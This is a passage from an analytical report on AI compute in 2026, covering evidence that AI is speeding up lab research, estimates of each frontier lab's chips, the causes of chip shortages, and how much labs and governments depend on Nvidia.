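The split matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research. The doubling counts only if it plausibly comes from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic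 risks from its July models were low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Whether reinforcement learning explains it

Epoch AI saw the acceleration in three of its four measures. Some of it may have come from a new training method. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability and improved two to three times as fast as other models. At about the same time, developers began to use much more reinforcement learning and gave models more compute to answer with, so the data aren't enough to separate these causes.

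If labs were quickly increasing a kind of training that had started very small, the resulting speedup should fade. The length of tasks that AI can complete had been growing about 10× a year, compared with about 3× before 2024. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute spending and could no longer grow faster than the rest.

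The timing fits Anthropic fairly well. Its rate of improvement jumped in late 2025, more than a year after OpenAI's, so METR may have compared Anthropic's reasoning era with a period when the company used reinforcement learning less. That would also help explain why the speed-up is smaller when all developers are included. METR, which saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, accepts that factors other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025 but claims that AI assistance has since become the main cause. If METR is right, progress should stay fast or speed up further through 2027, whereas a temporary boost from reinforcement learning should wear off.

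### When AI does the research

So far, labour and compute have been separate inputs, because labs pay people salaries and run experiments on chips. An AI system that does research also runs on chips, so a lab that relies on such systems must divide its compute between running them and running the experiments they design.

With Greenblatt's exponents and no human labour, the best division of compute is 55% for running AI researchers and 45% for experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 for a scenario about rapid AI progress, instead predicted that the leading company would use 35% of its compute for research experiments and only 5% to 10% to run its AI researchers. Synthetic data would take another 20%, and training runs and customers about 20% each. This split makes sense if additional AI researchers soon have little to do without more experiments.

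A chip shortage would do more damage if AI did all the research. When a lab with human researchers loses half its research compute, progress falls by about 27% in the Cobb–Douglas model and 33% in the strong-complements model. When AI does all the research, losing half the chips also halves the labour, so progress falls by 50% in both models. Talent could no longer make up for missing chips, because the AI researchers would need chips to run.

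If better software halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the lab gets twice the labour from the same chips. Progress then rises by 46% in the Cobb–Douglas model and 33% in the strong-complements model, and the resulting discoveries can reduce the compute AI researchers need even further. In the strong-complements model, this feedback soon runs out because progress can at most double without more compute for experiments. In the Cobb–Douglas model, it can continue as long as AI labour grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

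## Finding what limits the supply of computing power

If AI systems take over more of the research, labs will want even more chips. How many they can get depends on how many exist, who else is bidding for them and how quickly factories can make more.

### How much the leading labs have

Estimates of the world's stock of AI chips start from sales. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI uses executives' comments to investors to split data-centre revenue among chip models, then divides each model's revenue by its price. Adding the other makers gives about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if delivery and installation take one quarter, and 12 million if they take two.

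OpenAI's share is the easiest to estimate, since it has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how researchers converted this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. They assumed that OpenAI added the same mix of chips each year as Nvidia sold, and divided the power by what each type of server draws. As a check, they divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices and got 1.64 million.

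The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. It relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Growth late in the year and cheaper chips could explain the gap. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above one million for Anthropic is plausible.

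In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for five labs. The last column below shows each estimate divided by the 16 million chips that were probably running.

| Lab, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (millions) | 90% interval | Share of operating total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7% |
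| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 4% |

In May, Epoch AI concluded that these five labs together probably had less than half of the world's operating compute. The September figures add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million. The conclusion therefore holds unless chips take about half a year to come into use.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. A government that wants to find the chips should look at who owns them, but ownership doesn't show which lab is using them.

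Patel said in August 2026 that each of the two labs had started the year with about 2 gigawatts or less and would end it with more than 5, and that together they were taking about 30% of the capacity added worldwide. These figures aren't quite consistent. Patel also put the year's additions at 30 gigawatts, and 30% of that is 9, but growing from just under 4 gigawatts to just over 10 adds only 6 or 7, roughly a fifth of the total. The two labs had 15% to 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so taking a fifth of the new capacity would barely raise their share, while taking 30% would raise it fast.

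### What would count as a shortage

Signs of a chip shortage include rising rents for aging chips, limits on paying customers, products dropped for lack of capacity, and buyers paying extra for immediate delivery. All of these appeared in 2026. A company's wish for more chips at a lower price isn't evidence of a shortage by itself, because nearly any company would like that.

Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of renting a GPU (the type of chip Nvidia sells) rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Prices normally fall as better chips arrive. For example, a one-year H100 rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024.

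Late buyers paid much more than the average. Patel puts the usual cost of computing at $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, but says SpaceX has charged $25 million to $40 million. That is an increase from about $1.20–$1.80 to $3.00–$4.80 an hour per H100-equivalent, based on Epoch AI's figure of about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt for a typical Nvidia fleet at the end of 2025. SpaceX could charge this because its data centres were already built. Most builders need a signed customer before they can borrow, so they agree on a price years ahead. Patel therefore expects most deals to stay below $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. As a result, average prices understate how scarce chips are for a lab that needs them now.

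Customers felt the shortage too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had capped usage at peak hours, and that OpenAI had responded by promising to double its own limits. But OpenAI was also short of chips, and Albergotti reported that it shut down Sora, its video generator, to free some for other work. The labs that regretted buying too little told Albergotti that demand had surged, and also that they had failed to secure enough power, chips or data-centre space.

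Anthropic had been deliberately cautious about buying computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, which could bankrupt the company if demand fell short. Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March that this caution had left Anthropic worse off than OpenAI. Anthropic's shortage was thus partly a forecasting error that a bolder buyer might have avoided.

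The best evidence comes from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts, and its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 48% to 58% of revenue, according to *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026). That is a rise from about $5.5 billion to $9.8 billion, so short-term contracts probably made up about half of the quarter's bill. The company told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate a cost that had helped push it into an operating loss.

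The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. These are weaker evidence of a shortage, because companies might sign long contracts anyway to get lower prices and help builders borrow.

Even so, Anthropic found chips. In the spring it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. For a rich lab in 2026, the shortage meant high prices and delays, but there were still chips to buy.

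### From design to data centre

An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data. Factories make both on discs of silicon called wafers. Advanced packaging then joins them closely enough to exchange data at high speed. Each chip design needs these inputs in nearly fixed amounts, so output depends on whichever is scarcest:

chips = min(logic / a, memory / b, packaging / c)

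Here a, b and c are the amounts that one chip needs. According to Patel's podcast, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre logic wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Another 5,000 logic wafers would be no use without more memory to go with them.

The first step, design, decides who gets the wafers more than how many there are. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that Amazon's chip unit had won more 3-nanometre capacity after expanding its range of AI chips. Another good design would mostly take capacity from existing ones. The later steps determine the total:

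| Step | State in late 2026 | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (TSMC) | Short, and TSMC expects 2027 to be tighter | About 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4 to 5 for a new one |
| Advanced packaging | Short, but the gap is narrowing | Supply eased within about a year in 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Nearly sold out | Shortage expected through 2027 |
| Servers | Little public data | Weeks to about 3 months for installation |
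| Data centres | Local opposition in some US states | 1 to 2 years, longer for the largest |
| Electricity | Gas turbines scarce | 2 to 3 years for a very large plant |
| Finance | Available to builders with signed tenants | Depends on lenders' confidence |

Most of these lead times are estimates that Epoch AI made in 2025. It expected the total delay to grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing power. But builders can be faster than average, as xAI was when it finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days.

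**Packaging** was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The four leading US designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, were using almost all of TSMC's output of CoWoS, its packaging method for AI chips. TSMC has since expanded, and TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a forecast that the gap between supply and demand would shrink from about 20% in early 2026 to 10% by the end of the year.

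**Memory** became the limit in 2025. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only companies that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The four designers bought nearly all of it in the second half of that year, and newer chips need more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, while the older H200 has 141. Memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion rise in the designers' spending on components in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the component cost of their chips by the end of the year, up from 52% at the start of 2024. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

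**Logic wafers** were easier to get at first. Epoch AI found that the four designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025. They could therefore outbid makers of phones and computers for more. As AI chips move to the 3-nanometre process, there is less of this extra capacity left to buy. TSMC said on its 15 October investor call that demand exceeded supply, that 2027 would be tighter still and that chipmaking equipment was also scarce, as 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*.

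TSMC is building fast, but most of the new capacity will not be ready soon. 张's *台积电法说会* reports that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way and planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. The company's second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028.

High profits at the labs will not quickly produce more chip factories. Dylan Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, estimated that $6 billion invested in these factories adds enough capacity to make a gigawatt of AI chips every year. Each of those gigawatts could earn a lab $50 billion a year at the highest current rate Dylan Patel gives. Much of that pays for data centres, power and research, but the incentive to build is still enormous. However, it takes years for that incentive to reach suppliers further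 down the chain. The most advanced chips need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which need mirrors from Carl Zeiss. According to Dylan Patel, Zeiss only recently accepted that it would have to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, and even that may be too few.

### Whether power or money binds first

The shortage at the chip factories suggests that electricity is not the main limit worldwide, though many people expect it to be. If it were, data-centre builders would have no reason to order more chips than they could plug in, and the shortage should ease. Power can still delay a particular site. Patel describes buyers reselling turbines at a profit because a missing turbine can hold up an entire data centre, and points to data-centre bans and moratoriums in some US states.

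TSMC sent a team to the United States to check on power supplies and data-centre construction, and says that demand for chips still exceeds supply after allowing for those limits and for its customers' finances. TSMC had a reason to sound confident, since worries about AI spending were pushing down chip shares across Asia at the time. But it is also investing its own money based on this forecast and would suffer if the chips went unsold.

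Finance could become the limit quite suddenly. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, while it spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies borrow to build the capacity, and lenders rely on Anthropic's promise to pay. In one case, the chip company Broadcom is backing a $63 billion chip deal, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). If the labs earned less revenue than expected, lenders could stop funding new sites long before the factories caught up with demand. Patel thinks a lack of capital is already one reason suppliers don't expand faster.

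Memory is probably the tightest limit in late 2026, with advanced logic close behind. This ranking relies on statements from suppliers and analysts because the detailed data on components end in 2025. Logic could well become the tighter limit in 2027 as more AI chips move to 3 nanometres. Whichever of the two is scarcer, chip production currently limits the industry as a whole more than electricity or finance does.

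### How long the top labs can outgrow the world

Epoch AI works out how long labs could keep outgrowing the world's supply, using the example of two labs that together have 20% of its compute. Their compute grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×, so their share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. This result is sensitive to how fast the world's computing capacity grows. Epoch AI suggests that spending growth of 70% a year implies roughly 2× to 3× growth in capacity, and at 2× the labs would run out of available capacity in less than half the time.

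| Years from the start | Share if the world grows 3× | Share if the world grows 2.5× | Share if the world grows 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% | 80% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% | Impossible |
| 4 | 63% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5 | 84% | Impossible | Impossible |

The labs would probably meet resistance well before they reached 100%. In the 3× case, everyone else's compute would grow by only 28% in the fifth year, even though the world's total would triple. Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to control most of the world's compute by the end of 2028. Google, Meta and Amazon might also refuse to sell. The labs could afford such prices only if they were free to release their best models.

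Once the labs can't increase their share of the world's computing power, they can keep growing their compute 4× a year only if world production also grows 4× a year. In 2025, the largest cloud companies spent about 70% more than the year before, and the world installed 2.7 times as much new compute, so a dollar bought roughly 1.6 times as much. If compute per dollar kept improving at that rate, spending would have to rise 2.5-fold every year. At the slower long-run rate of about 30% a year, spending would have to triple every year.

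Spending would then grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to between $6 trillion and $9 trillion in 2029. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise the labs' growth in compute must slow. Their compute would still grow even with flat spending, because the world would keep adding chips each year and each new generation would be better than the last.

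While the leading labs still have room to grow, a fall in world chip production would hurt them less than other buyers. Prices would rise, and the companies and universities that earn least from each chip would be the first to stop buying.

### When a shortage for customers slows research

Most of the evidence of shortage in 2026 came from serving customers, and final training runs were much less affected. Patel says pretraining for Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. If Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the time, that was at most a seventh of its capacity for about a sixth of a year, or about 2.4% of what its chips could do in a year. By Patel's account, the difficulty of coordinating many clusters limits the size of a run more than the number of chips a lab has does.

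Research is more exposed because it can use many of the same chips that serve customers. Patel's typical lab uses 50% of its compute for research, 10% for developing models for release and 40% for serving customers. Suppose customer demand rises by half and the lab can't get more chips. Serving everyone would take 60% of its compute. The lab can keep serving at 40% and turn away a third of the demand, or it can take the other 20 points from research, cutting research's share from 50% to 30%. With labour unchanged, that cut slows software progress by about 20% in the Cobb–Douglas model and 25% in the strong-complements model.

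The lab can also rent more chips. Anthropic was willing to pay so much for them because renting costs less than taking capacity away from customers. At $50 million of revenue per megawatt, taking away 100 megawatts costs $5 billion a year, while renting the same capacity at SpaceX's prices costs $2.5 billion to $4 billion. Labs that are short of capacity to serve eager customers will therefore bid up rents. Smaller labs with few customers must then pay more for their experiments, which can slow their research.

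Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some of Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and Epoch AI notes that a lab may not be able to move that capacity to research. Epoch estimates that this capacity made up about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

Patel argues that labs have recently moved chips the other way, from customers to research. Anthropic was adding more compute every month, but by August its monthly revenue gains had stopped increasing, so Patel infers that more of the new chips were going to research. That is possible, but revenue growth could have slowed for other reasons. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, and newer models may need more computing for each request. If Patel is right, a lab may limit customers' use in order to give research more chips, and customers' complaints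 would then be a poor guide to whether its researchers are short of chips.

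## Assessing how far frontier labs depend on Nvidia

A lab can train a frontier model without Nvidia's chips. Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, called TPUs (tensor processing units). But Google began designing them more than a decade ago, and most other labs still rely heavily on Nvidia. The extent of that reliance affects what labs pay for computing power and how much a government can achieve by regulating one company.

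### Nvidia's share of computing power

Published figures for Nvidia's share of AI chips or computing power range from about 60% to 90%. In August 2026, 夏军雄's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* put Nvidia at about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy calculation in AI. In November, Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, cited industry estimates of around 80%. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), published the same day as Koh's article, says Nvidia supplies about 60% of AI computing power.

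The figures differ mainly because they measure different things. The table below adds up Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2025, the last full quarter in its sales data. The last column shows spending per unit of computing power.

| Designer | Share of computing power sold | Share of spending on chips | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61% | 77% | $16,600 |
| Google (TPU) | 20% | 7% | $4,500 |
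| Amazon (Trainium) | 10% | 4% | $5,900 |
| AMD (Instinct) | 5% | 4% | $10,200 |
| Huawei (Ascend) | 3% | 7% | $28,400 |

Nvidia's share of spending is larger because its customers pay nearly four times as much for each H100-equivalent as Google pays for its TPUs. This comparison slightly overstates Google's price advantage. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the TPU's architecture and buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. The TPU price therefore includes Broadcom's profit but none for Google. The comparison is also based on peak speed, which leaves out memory and networking, where Nvidia's products may be worth more.

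The 90% figure probably counts only chips that any company can buy. In 2025, Google and Amazon kept nearly all of their chips in their own data centres and rented them out. Excluding those chips raises Nvidia's share of the computing power sold from 61% to 88%. For a lab that rents from cloud companies, 61% is the better guide, because the lab can also rent Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

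Nvidia's share of the computing power sold each quarter stayed between 61% and 65% from the start of 2024, while the total roughly quadrupled, so Nvidia and its rivals both grew very fast. Epoch AI is least sure of Amazon's numbers, but doubling them would lower Nvidia's share only to about 55%. The three-fifths figure from November 2026 suggests little has changed since, although it may come from the same data.

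### Which chips each lab uses

Labs seldom say which chips they used for a given model, so the table relies mostly on their suppliers, data centres and contracts.

| Lab | Main chips at the end of 2025 | Moves since then or under way |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia | Developing its own chip with Broadcom, and buying from AMD |
| Anthropic | Trainium, TPU and Nvidia | Larger orders for Trainium and TPUs, and rental of Nvidia chips from SpaceX |
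| Google DeepMind | TPU | Google has begun to sell TPUs to other companies |
| Meta | Nvidia, with some AMD | Small numbers of its own chips, and rented capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| xAI | Nvidia | SpaceX rents some of the capacity to other labs |

OpenAI and xAI have depended on Nvidia most. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power is not independent evidence of OpenAI's dependence, because it assumes that OpenAI bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia sold. OpenAI is trying to reduce its dependence by developing a chip, code-named Jalapeno, with Broadcom. It also signed cloud contracts with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, either of which could give it access to non-Nvidia chips.

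Meta is also mainly an Nvidia customer. Epoch AI attributes most sales of AMD's Instinct chips to Meta and Microsoft, but AMD sells too few to replace much of Nvidia's supply. Meta and Microsoft also design their own chips, but Epoch AI notes that they produce far fewer than Google or Amazon.

Anthropic has the most varied chip supply. Amazon's Indiana campus, which uses Trainium2 chips, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 40% of Anthropic's estimated total. Anthropic rents more Trainium chips elsewhere, along with TPUs and Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google in April 2026, and Amazon aimed to bring one gigawatt of Trainium online for Anthropic that year.

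Nvidia supplied roughly 55% to 67% of the five labs' combined compute at the end of 2025, assuming that OpenAI, Meta and xAI used only Nvidia chips and DeepMind used none. The share is 55% if Anthropic had no Nvidia chips either, and 67% if all of Anthropic's compute outside the Indiana campus ran on them. The labs as a group therefore depended on Nvidia about as much as the wider market did, but this average combines labs that could hardly have trained a model without Nvidia with DeepMind, which didn't need it.

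A lab's existing chips also don't always show where it will get its next ones. When Anthropic ran short of chips in 2026, it rented xAI's Colossus 1 and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier, and both run Nvidia chips. More companies own Nvidia chips than any other kind, so they are the easiest to find at short notice. Even a lab that trains mostly on other hardware may need them when demand rises faster than it planned.

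Nvidia may also be getting stronger in inference, the running of trained models for customers. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, reported in June that its dominance was spreading there from training. Inference looks easier for a rival to enter, because a model can answer a request on a few chips, while a large training run must coordinate many thousands. According to 夏军雄, about 150 companies are working on more than 200 AI chip designs, many of them for inference. Few of these companies yet have the scale to supply a frontier lab.

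### Several designers, one manufacturer

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. The US merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. For the designers in the first table, using slightly more precise shares, the calculation is

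61.0² + 20.5² + 10.0² + 5.2² + 3.4² ≈ 4,280

TSMC makes the chips of all the designers except Huawei. If another company made all of Huawei's, the index for manufacturing is

96.6² + 3.4² ≈ 9,340

| Market in the third quarter of 2025 | Largest company | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Design, all AI chips | Nvidia, 61% | 4,280 |
| Design, without Google's and Amazon's chips | Nvidia, 88% | 7,750 |
| Manufacturing | TSMC, 97% | 9,340 |

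If Google took 20 percentage points of the market from Nvidia, the index for design would fall to about 3,460, but the index for manufacturing would not change. A lab that divides its orders between Nvidia, Google and Amazon protects itself against a design flaw or price rise at one company, but not against an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan. High-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make, is another shared weakness.

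Labs that design their own chips also tend to use the same few partners. Google and OpenAI both work with Broadcom. The Machine Behind AI, an online guide without a named author, puts Broadcom's share of the custom AI chip market at about 70% and Marvell's at about 25%. Those shares alone would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 5,500. The figures are rough, but they suggest that a lab can leave Nvidia and end up in a market just as concentrated.

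### What makes switching costly

The best-known obstacle to switching away from Nvidia is CUDA, its software for programming its chips. Researchers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which describes the calculation without much reference to the hardware. The framework relies on thousands of small programs called kernels to carry out each operation on the chip. Engineers tune the most important kernels to a particular chip's memory and number formats. A lab that switches chips can keep most of the model's code, but it must replace and test the tuned kernels or accept slower training.

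Koh explains that a company whose products rely on CUDA has its whole codebase tied to Nvidia, so switching is a hassle even when a rival's chips are cheaper or faster. Nvidia also supports open-source developers, so many engineers learn its tools before they join a lab. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open models, which may increase its influence on these engineers.

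Networking also makes it harder to switch away from Nvidia. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so a slow connection leaves them idle. Nvidia sells most of its recent chips in racks that join 72 of them with its own links, and networking brought in 15% to 20% of its data-centre revenue in recent years. Google and Amazon connect their chips differently, so a lab that switches to theirs must also change how it divides a model across chips and how it recovers when one fails.

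These costs are largely fixed, while the savings grow with the amount of computing a lab buys. Switching pays if

saving rate × yearly computing bill > yearly cost of supporting another chip

Suppose another chip does the same work as Nvidia's for 30% less, but supporting it costs $300 million a year in engineering and testing. Switching then saves money only for a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on computing. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion in 2025, so it could have saved up to $2 billion before support costs. The 30% and $300 million figures are invented, but the example helps explain why the largest labs use several kinds of chip while most smaller companies stay with Nvidia.

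Contracts and investments can tie a lab to a supplier even when its software could run on other chips. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the company's long cloud commitments with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. But many of these commitments tie Anthropic to Amazon and Google, which compete with Nvidia. Amazon, Google and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic. When OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price as the project met its targets. AMD was in effect paying a large customer to take on the cost of switching.

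### What Anthropic gained and lost by using three kinds of chip

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a frontier lab using several kinds of chip. It has called Amazon its main training partner, and it serves Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips. A lab more naturally gives each kind of chip its own training runs or customers, because if it mixed them within one run, the faster chips would keep sitting idle while the slower ones finished.

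Public figures allow only a rough estimate of the saving. Anthropic's computing bill in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, and it ended the year with about 68% as much computing power, by Epoch AI's central estimates. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that Anthropic paid about 38% less per H100-equivalent. The true saving was probably smaller because Anthropic's capacity seems to have grown late in the year. The capacity estimates are also uncertain enough to change the result a lot.

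Anthropic's account of faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 shows some of the difficulties of running a model on several hardware platforms. Two of the three faults affected its TPU servers. One was a configuration error that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other involved a bug in the compiler that prepares programs for TPUs, which could make the model drop the most likely next token. Anthropic took weeks to sort out the overlapping symptoms, partly because they differed between platforms.

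Anthropic still considered the arrangement worthwhile, since it went on to order far more Trainium chips and TPUs. Those orders are stronger evidence of the arrangement's value than the estimated saving, but because chips were scarce in 2026, Anthropic might have bought almost any it could get.

### What a lab pays for depending on one supplier

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026. 夏军雄 puts the price of one of Nvidia's high-end chips at about $30,000 and the company's margin about 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. At a 75% margin, a $30,000 chip costs $7,500 to make. A rival with the same production cost and a 55% margin would charge about $16,700. Switching would save a lab less than the difference if the rival's chip were slower or the lab had to rewrite a lot of software.

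The margin has held up despite growing competition. It was 73.4% a year earlier, and data-centre revenue has since more than doubled to $107.6 billion. Nvidia expects the margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter. Competition could explain the drop, but so could more expensive memory or the early costs of its new Rubin chips.

In a shortage, a customer's place in the queue can matter more than the price. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told journalists and analysts in October 2026 that because Nvidia is the one standard architecture, it can ship computing power elsewhere if a customer's site is late. Nick Patience, the analyst whose question prompted this answer, found the position interesting from the standpoint of national sovereignty. It should also worry labs, because the standardization that helps them find chips elsewhere also makes it easy for Nvidia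 to give their chips to another customer.

Nvidia has also reserved much of its future production in advance. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary. The goods Nvidia sold that quarter cost it about $29 billion, so the commitments equal more than three years of costs at that rate, or less if sales keep growing. A rival with an excellent design may struggle to get enough wafers and memory to produce it in large numbers, so labs that want to leave Nvidia must consider whether a rival has secured manufacturing capacity as well as how good its chip is.

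A delay to one product can affect every lab that planned around it. In 2024, Nvidia had to correct a flaw in its Blackwell chips that lowered the share of usable chips from the factory, and large shipments began later than customers had hoped. A lab whose compute grows 4× a year should have about 1.41 times as much (4^(1/4)) after three months. If all the new chips arrive three months late, the lab ends that period with 29% less compute than planned, or 15% less if half of them come from an unaffected supplier.

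If research compute fell short by these amounts, software progress would slow by about 14% and 7%, respectively, under Greenblatt's formula until the chips arrived. Most labs could tolerate this for one quarter. Losing its only supplier for a year would hurt a lab much more, because it would miss a planned fourfold increase in compute.

### One supplier as a tool and a risk for governments

A government can regulate one company more easily than many. An export rule that applied only to Nvidia, which publishes its chips' specifications, would cover about 61% of the computing power sold. Adding Google and Amazon would raise this to 91%, and adding AMD would bring it to nearly 97%. All four companies are American, so the US government can reach nearly all the world's AI chips, and it would have almost as much control if the four had equal market shares.

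A dominant supplier may also know less about its customers than one would expect. Most Nvidia chips go into servers that other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, assemble and sell. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia itself made up only a fifth of its data-centre revenue. A regulator tracing the chips would therefore need records from many intermediaries. US authorities faced this problem when they began examining whether Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, had helped route chips to China.

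Governments outside the United States have less control. Huang's remark implies that if a European country delays a data centre, for example through strict planning rules, the chips meant for it could go to another country. TPUs and Trainium chips would give such a country some bargaining power over price, but they come from American companies too.

Concentration also gives Nvidia political influence, because a government that relies on one company to carry out its rules gives that company a strong say in them. Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion in a single quarter, and Patience describes Huang as having been the company's main channel to both Washington and Beijing. In January 2025, Nvidia called the Biden administration's rule on worldwide chip exports "misguided", and the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. Other companies and several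 allied governments had also objected, so it is unclear how much Nvidia influenced the decision. Nvidia has also opposed kill switches on its chips, which matters for any plan to control them after sale.

Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026 showed another risk of depending on Nvidia. The Information's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, Creating Uncertainty for the AI Sector* described the news as shaking one of the foundations of the AI economy. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's exit rocks Nvidia and creates openings for rivals* reported that technology analysts saw an opening for competitors. Patience expected very little to change for customers in the short term, because demand doesn't depend on who runs Nvidia and the company has planned its products years ahead.

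The early evidence supports Patience. Five days after the resignation, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, up from $115.8 billion. The forecast quarter has an extra week, so the underlying growth is only about 4%, but the forecast shows no sign of customers leaving. It is weaker evidence about the longer term, since labs and cloud companies order chips far in advance.

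Competition authorities have been examining Nvidia since at least 2023, when French officials began an inquiry into the market for graphics chips. Nvidia has told investors that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea have asked for information, including about its investments in AI developers and how it allocates supply. In September 2025, China's market regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law in connection with its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. The finding came during trade talks between China and the United States, so it may have been partly a bargaining move.

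Nvidia says that it wins on merit and that customers can choose what suits them best. In November 2025, after reports that Meta might buy TPUs, it also described its platform as the only one that runs every AI model. Google and Anthropic have built frontier models largely on other chips, which supports the claim about choice. But a company with a small computing bill has much less choice, because the engineering needed to switch would cost more than it saved. An authority could reasonably conclude both that Nvidia makes the most convenient product and that customers pay more because leaving Nvidia is hard.

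### Whether better software loosens the tie to Nvidia

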